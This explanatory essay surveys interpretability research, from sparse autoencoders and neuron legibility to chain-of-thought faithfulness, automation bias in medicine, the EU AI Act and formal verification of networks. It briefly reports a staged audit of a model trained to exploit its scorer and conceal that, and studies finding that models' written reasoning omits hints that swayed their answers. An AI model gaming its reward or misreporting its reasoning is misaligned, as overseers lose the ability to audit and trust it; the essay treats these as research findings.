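Real networks come with no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. One kind kept its feature directions at their random starting values, a second kept them close to those values, and a third froze the weights that decide when each feature is active. The networks were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, two openly available language models. The paper summarises the results with these scores, where higher is better:

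| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Features match their written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A few features are enough to detect a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a feature changes only the intended fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison undermines the tests more than the features. A high score evidently doesn't require learned directions, but every handicapped autoencoder still learned something. Even autoencoders with frozen directions could learn when to use each one. The second kind could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which allows many different directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Trained autoencoders may therefore contain real features that these tests cannot distinguish from features that score well by chance.

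### Practical tasks and audits

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders were better than simpler tools at a practical task. In a March 2025 report, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that were absent from training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Probes limited to autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team moved its effort away from autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders also underperform even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for concept detection and model steering.

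One reply is that these tasks favour the simpler tools. If researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, they can train a probe to detect it directly. Autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in an audit of a model that may have a hidden flaw.

Anthropic staged such an audit in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams also had the training data, so the result shows the value of access more clearly than the value of autoencoders. In this audit, the autoencoders gave investigators leads that they had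 to confirm in other ways, which is less than the highly accurate MRI scan of a model to which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the field's goal.

### The argument that neurons are already readable

A more radical reply is that researchers never needed the autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposed the working hypothesis that most neurons are legible as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write the early papers that persuaded many researchers of the opposite.

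The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed shape. This explanation also fits examples beyond the two it was meant to explain. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

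Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to respond to mixes of unrelated concepts. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had broader neurons rather than more mixed ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. More mixing would be expected in smaller networks if superposition forces a network to combine unrelated concepts when it runs out of neurons.

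Much of the remaining mixture comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with two unrelated meanings on opposite sides would therefore count as two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what "one thing" means.

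In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, interpretable by its most generous measure. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error could shift this figure by about four points, and differences in how people judge "one main meaning" could shift it much more.

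Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations at each step raised the loss by 2.9%. That is roughly the effect of training with 40% less computation on the Guide Labs curve, which comes from much smaller models, so the weak activations are not negligible.

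The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a neuron for Colorado is more likely to be confused with one for Utah than with one for cooking. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

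Sparsity in one model does not show what happens in larger ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% extra loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Individual neurons may well be narrower and easier to name in a larger model, but a reader who wants to follow one prediction has about twenty times as many of them to put together.

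Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that supports the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

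Neurons have practical uses too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found for autoencoder features.

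Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded that the outlook has changed much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Nanda's view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a harmful plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Naming each neuron would not reveal this, and a method that explains most of what each neuron does could still miss something important. Cammarata, by contrast, expects each neuron people understand to make its neighbours easier to understand. This is still a prediction, and the essay labels its strongest form speculative.

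### Can people read a model's written reasoning instead?

Many of the strongest language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to read because it is in ordinary language, and it comes from the full model with no loss of ability. But the model produces this text the same way it produces any other text, and training doesn't ensure that it describes the computation behind the answer.

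When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. Anthropic's circuit tracing instead showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that found its last digit.

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another group at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion of the right answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

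Written reasoning may be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in a leading model. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. A model can use a hint without doing this, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about long calculations, where leaving out a step could make the answer wrong.

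This advantage depends on the model's design. Astral Codex Ten describes an alternative, recurrence, in which the last layer's output goes straight back to the first as a list of thousands of numbers. Such a model can continue a long calculation without writing any of it down, so people can follow it only by using probes and autoencoders or by examining neurons.

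## Why do black-box methods reduce human involvement, and does readability restore it?

Reading a network is useful only if someone can act on what they read. People can do this when they design the model, use it to decide a case, or look for the cause of a failure. A black box limits their involvement in each of these situations but rarely eliminates it.

### Designing the model

A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous cannot enter that fact directly into an ordinary neural network. No single weight holds the effect of asthma, so the developers have to change the training data or the loss, retrain the network, and test whether its behaviour has changed. In an additive model, the doctor can set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it.

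Experts can still influence a black box through its inputs. Weld also suggests repairing the pneumonia model by adding a column that records whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. After retraining, the model could associate the good outcomes with the specialist's care instead of the asthma. Developers could add the same column to a neural network's data, but they would first have to discover the problem. They would then have to check the repair by running the network on many invented patients, whereas the additive model's developers could look at the new asthma graph.

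Anyone can add knowledge to a language model by writing an instruction in the prompt. But the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and testing is the only practical way to find out how reliably the model follows it.

### Deciding a case

The 86-year-old in the pneumonia example had a predicted risk of death of 54%. The doctor might suspect that a badly fitted cuff produced the very low blood pressure reading. The additive model shows that this reading added one point to the total. Without it, the total falls from 0.15 to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. A black box would give only the 54%, which the doctor could accept or override. The doctor could perhaps rerun the model with a normal blood pressure, but the output wouldn't show that this was the number to check.

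In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and the skills they need for taking over fade without practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer has the job because it decides faster or weighs more information than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

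People who monitor a machine often trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. The least experienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The groups were tiny, but the change among the least experienced readers was large.

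A person may even see the right answer and still defer to the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images and sometimes received a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases that they put in the correct diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they changed their recommendation for the patient to follow the estimate. Explaining the image would probably not have helped in these cases, because the trainees had already understood it.

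### Do people lose their skills?

Colonoscopy provides some evidence on Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date.

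The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If both figures are right, doctors who rely on such a tool detect adenomas less often when it is off than they did before they had it, and this drop is about three-quarters the size of the gain from using it.

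Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspects over-reliance on AI partly caused the drop. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients might also explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, but the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous ones.

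A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
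|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The apparent lasting gain in their last figure disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding the smallest adenomas. The trial also can't exclude a moderate loss, since its 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk that researchers have seen in one study and not in others.

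Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared an opaque tool with a readable one, so they can't show that opacity was the cause. Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible remedy. But a tool that explained each mark would still do the searching, which is the skill the doctor needs to practice.

### Finding the cause of a failure

After an accident, an investigator can run a black box again on the recorded inputs and change them one at a time to see which ones mattered. This may be enough for a simple failure, but it can mislead when either of two inputs would have produced the same output on its own, as when a fire alarm detects both smoke and heat. The investigator also has no intermediate step to point to.

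Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or detected them and wrongly predicted that they would stop. These failures need different repairs and may be the fault of different suppliers, but in both cases the record shows only that the car did not brake. A readable variable for "pedestrian ahead" would distinguish the two failures. Weld argues that courts need this kind of understanding to assess liability. A network can also make mistakes that no human driver would make, so knowing how people usually fail is little help to an investigator.

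Readable parts help only with failures that pass through them. If the car's pedestrian variable was wrong, the investigator would still have to find out why the unreadable layers below it produced that value. The cause may also lie outside the model. The asthma graph shows a false pattern, but only someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients could explain it. Anthropic's staged audit is some evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps investigators.

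### A readable network for brain signals

Hospitals use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to watch for seizures in intensive care patients. Many of these patients have seizure-like patterns that are also linked to disability and death, but even experts often disagree about what a recording shows. Barnett, Guo and colleagues, including Rudin, built a prototype network to help clinicians classify these patterns (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, 2024).

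The researchers used 50,697 recordings of 50 seconds each, from 2,711 patients. A total of 124 people labelled the middle ten seconds of the recordings as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other". Any two of them agreed only 52% of the time on average, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the right answer. They trained the network on about half of the recordings, and it classifies a new recording in four steps.

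1. Ordinary, unreadable layers turn the recording into a list of 1,275 numbers.
2. The network compares this list with its prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 people had labelled. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
3. It multiplies each similarity by the prototype's affinity for a class, a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score for the class.
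4. It converts the six scores into probabilities.

In an example from the network's interface, the three most important prototypes have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 and affinities of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Multiplying the two gives their contributions, which are 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417. The third prototype is the least similar to the patient's recording but contributes the most because it has the highest affinity. A doctor can look at all three prototype recordings and judge whether they resemble the patient's.

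Unlike in ProtoPNet, some prototypes belong to two classes at once. If a case matches a prototype halfway between a seizure and a seizure-like pattern, the doctor can see that it is borderline, which may affect how aggressively they treat it.

Barnett and colleagues compared the network with SPaRCNet, the leading black box for this task. The table gives each network's AUC for telling one class from all the others (guessing gives 0.5).

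| Pattern | Prototype network | Black box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Periodic discharges, one-sided | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Periodic discharges, both sides | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, one-sided | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rhythmic slow waves, both sides | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The prototype network was slightly more accurate overall, so readability did not visibly reduce accuracy here. But its unreadable layers started from SPaRCNet's weights, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training instead of the prototypes. Neither network was reliable at identifying seizures. Averaged over different alarm thresholds, about 25% of the prototype network's seizure alarms were correct, compared with 19% of SPaRCNet's. On 1,500 recordings from another hospital, the prototype network's average AUC was 0.85, down from 0.91.

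To test whether the network helps people, the researchers asked medical staff to classify 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. One group had help in the first round and the other in the second. With help, they saw the network's probabilities and a similar prototype beside the recording. Eight of the 13 people invited completed both rounds. The eight included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, but no EEG specialists.

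All eight non-specialists improved, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. The share of seizures they recognised rose from 45% to 65%. These are large gains, and they matter because non-specialists may be the only staff available at night. But the test recordings were easier than those in normal practice, because the researchers chose ones on which the experts largely agreed.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from readability. The participants saw the network's prediction as well as the prototype, and could have improved just by copying the prediction. To separate the two effects, another group would have needed to see the prediction alone or a black box's prediction. *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2024), reports that the participants did better than people who had used a similar black box. But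 the black-box results come from an earlier study, so differences in the participants or the recordings might explain the gap.

Barnett and colleagues write that the explanation exactly matches the network's reasoning, but acknowledge that this is true only of the final steps. A doctor can see that the network rates two recordings as similar, but has to guess whether it compared the height of the waves, the gaps between them or something else.

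### People can miss errors in a model they can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of readability in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features or all eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

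People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so the model was readable in that sense. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, which was far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights lowered the estimate less than people who saw a black box, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

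Two further experiments suggest why people were worse at correcting the readable model's mistakes. In one, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and those with the readable version then did so better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. Estimates were also worst among people who saw all eight weights.

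The participants were members of the public recruited online, who worked through cases one at a time with the model's answer already on the screen. Doctors might do better with a readable model of their own specialty. The doctors who found the asthma error read the whole model before anyone used it, looking for patterns that made no medical sense. Readability may therefore help more with design than with individual decisions, where the person needs to notice that a case is unusual. Software can flag unusual cases whether or not the model is readable.

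### When explanations help

Even without reading a model, people usually do better with AI than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

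Two of the tasks show how this happens. On one, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. On the other task, AI classified birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task also seem to be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

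The EEG participants scored only 47% alone, so they were probably more like the people judging hotel reviews. Their rise to 71% is a typical gain from an accurate assistant, and they may still have done worse than the network on its own.

Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to most experiments giving people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

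Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments, comparing people working with AI against the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. People may learn to use an explanation only by seeing when it accompanies a wrong answer.

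None of the experiments varied feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results involved both feedback and explanations. Experiments with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the pattern justifies a proper trial but does not yet establish cause. If the pattern holds, readability will help most in jobs where people soon learn whether they were right, such as colonoscopy with a laboratory report on each polyp. It will help less in lending, because a loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

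### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems. Some are stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and others are parts of products such as medical devices. The act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the foreseeable conditions that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article does not require that anyone can follow the system's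 internal steps, so a black box with good instructions could probably comply.

Article 14 is about human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
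- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article requires that operators be able to override a decision or stop the system, which is already possible with a black box. It does not require that they be able to correct one step and keep the rest, as the doctor did with the blood pressure reading.

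*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the act relies too heavily on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also expects the duty to enable awareness of the bias to be hard to enforce. The apartment experiments support the point about design, because asking people for their own estimates first and flagging unusual cases both changed how well they corrected the model.

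Neither article applies yet. The requirements for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act a few days earlier. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities' procedures. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). The National Law Review notes that medical devices are in the later group, so a hospital's AI tool for colonoscopy or EEG would normally have until August 2028. Providers who follow the standards will be legally presumed to comply, so the standards will largely determine how much transparency is "sufficient".

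## Why is it hard to validate a network before mission-critical use?

Software is mission-critical when its failure can kill people, destroy a vehicle, harm a patient or make an operation fail. Before such software is used, engineers verify that it meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need in real conditions. They developed their methods for programs that people write line by line, and a trained network lacks much of what those methods rely on.

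### How critical software wins approval

Suppose an aircraft needs an alarm for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers begin with a written requirement that the alarm sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. A programmer turns this into a line of code, and the engineers record which requirement the line implements. They remove or justify any line that implements no requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

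Testers then check that their cases cover the code, and here three cases are enough. The alarm should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up, and stay silent when it is low with the gear down or high with the gear up. Each silent case differs from the first in only one condition, so the tests show that each condition affects the alarm. Aviation authorities expect this kind of coverage for the most critical software.

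A network that detects pedestrians is hard to validate because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers collect labelled pictures instead, and these pictures become part of the requirement. If none of them shows a person in a wheelchair, a reviewer who reads only the written documents won't notice the gap. The written requirements are also hard to formalize, because a realistic requirement for a network is a probability, such as detecting 99.9% of pedestrians. Brat (2021), in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, notes that NASA's tool for writing formal requirements would need an extension to handle probabilities.

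Reviewers can't trace a network's weights to requirements either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with aeroplanes, whose wings and wheels have clear roles. Training adjusts all of a network's parts together and doesn't supply a description of what each neuron does, so a reviewer can't pick out the weights that serve no requirement.

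Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network because the program that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph can execute every line. Testers could instead count the combinations of active and inactive units that their tests cover, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Brat describes NASA's work on coverage for networks as early, and lists two unanswered questions: what characterises a network's failures, and how to represent its faults.

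Ordinary critical software is approved largely because people can reason about how its parts produce its behaviour. Without that reasoning, approval of a network has to depend much more on how it behaves in tests.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

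(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hospital that wants to show that a network misreads fewer than one scan in 1,000 must test it on about 3,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and find no mistakes, which is laborious but feasible. To show that a flight system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

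In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

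They also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Three networks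 trained on the same pictures would probably share mistakes too, because the same kinds of pictures would be missing from their training.

Systems that make decisions infrequently are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 1.3 years. However, this would still require about 420 million test cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each.

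These calculations also apply to conventional software. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Unlike a neural network, conventional software also comes with readable code and a record of why each part is there.

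### Why a good average can mislead

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Suppose a car's network classifies 99.5% of road scenes correctly in clear weather and 60% in snow. If 1% of the test pictures contain snow, its test accuracy is 0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 60%, or 99.1%. In a city where 30% of scenes contain snow, the same network is right only 87.7% of the time.

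Real networks lose accuracy in this way. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a small network trained to recognise German traffic signs correctly classified 96.5% of German signs, 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs. Its developers had removed foreign sign types with no German counterpart, so the network had been trained on every category in the test. Its error rate on Chinese signs was still about five times as high as on German ones. The EEG network that helped clinicians classify brain activity also did worse on recordings from another hospital.

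A test set can resemble the training data too closely. Brat's group at NASA worked on a network that follows a path by classifying single video frames. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of most test frames in the training set. The group instead assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. It also built a series of test sets increasingly different from the training data. The drop in accuracy from one set to the next gives some idea of how far conditions can change before the network becomes unsafe, at least for the kinds of change the researchers thought to include.

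Engineers can't anticipate every situation a network will face. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that nobody can completely describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle will operate. Engineers have to decide which conditions are relevant, but anything physically possible can happen on a road. Even on a motorway, where conditions are comparatively simple, a car may meet a cyclist who isn't allowed there. The driver of an older car handles such surprises, but a driverless car has to handle them itself.

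### How a solver proves something about a network

Formal verification avoids sampling. A verification tool treats the network as a mathematical formula and tries either to prove that a property holds for every input in some range or to find a counterexample. A common property is robustness to small changes. If x is a photograph and c is its correct class, the property requires

score of c > score of every other class

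for every picture whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε. If ε is 1/255, each value may move by one brightness level. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values. If each could only rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there would already be about 10^1,466 pictures to test.

The solver calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over its rivals. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. Suppose x now stands for a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and a network with two hidden units computes the lead as

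lead = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The simplest method finds the possible range of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to show that the lead is always positive, because the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

The solver can then split the range in two. When x is positive, the second unit is 0, and when x is negative, the first unit is 0. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the property holds over the whole range. Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound.

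Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most the straight line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines always add up to 1, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the solver doesn't have to split. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools now run on graphics chips and combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

In a large network, even good bounds leave some units undecided, and each split can double the number of cases, so fifty splits could produce 2^50, or about a quadrillion. Guy Katz and colleagues, who studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. A fast method for every network would therefore also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

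One of those problems is a kind of logic puzzle, and it is easy to see how a network can contain one. Let a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up the results for a long list of such conditions. If a solver could always tell quickly whether the total can reach the number of conditions, it could also tell quickly whether the puzzle has a solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations to consider.

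NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 100 puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables.

### What current tools can verify

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition. Each query asks about one property of one network.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
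|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
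| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. The original queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools have now answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Each network has only 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state safety properties in terms of them. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The 47 disproved queries are also useful because each comes with a specific input on which the network violates the property.

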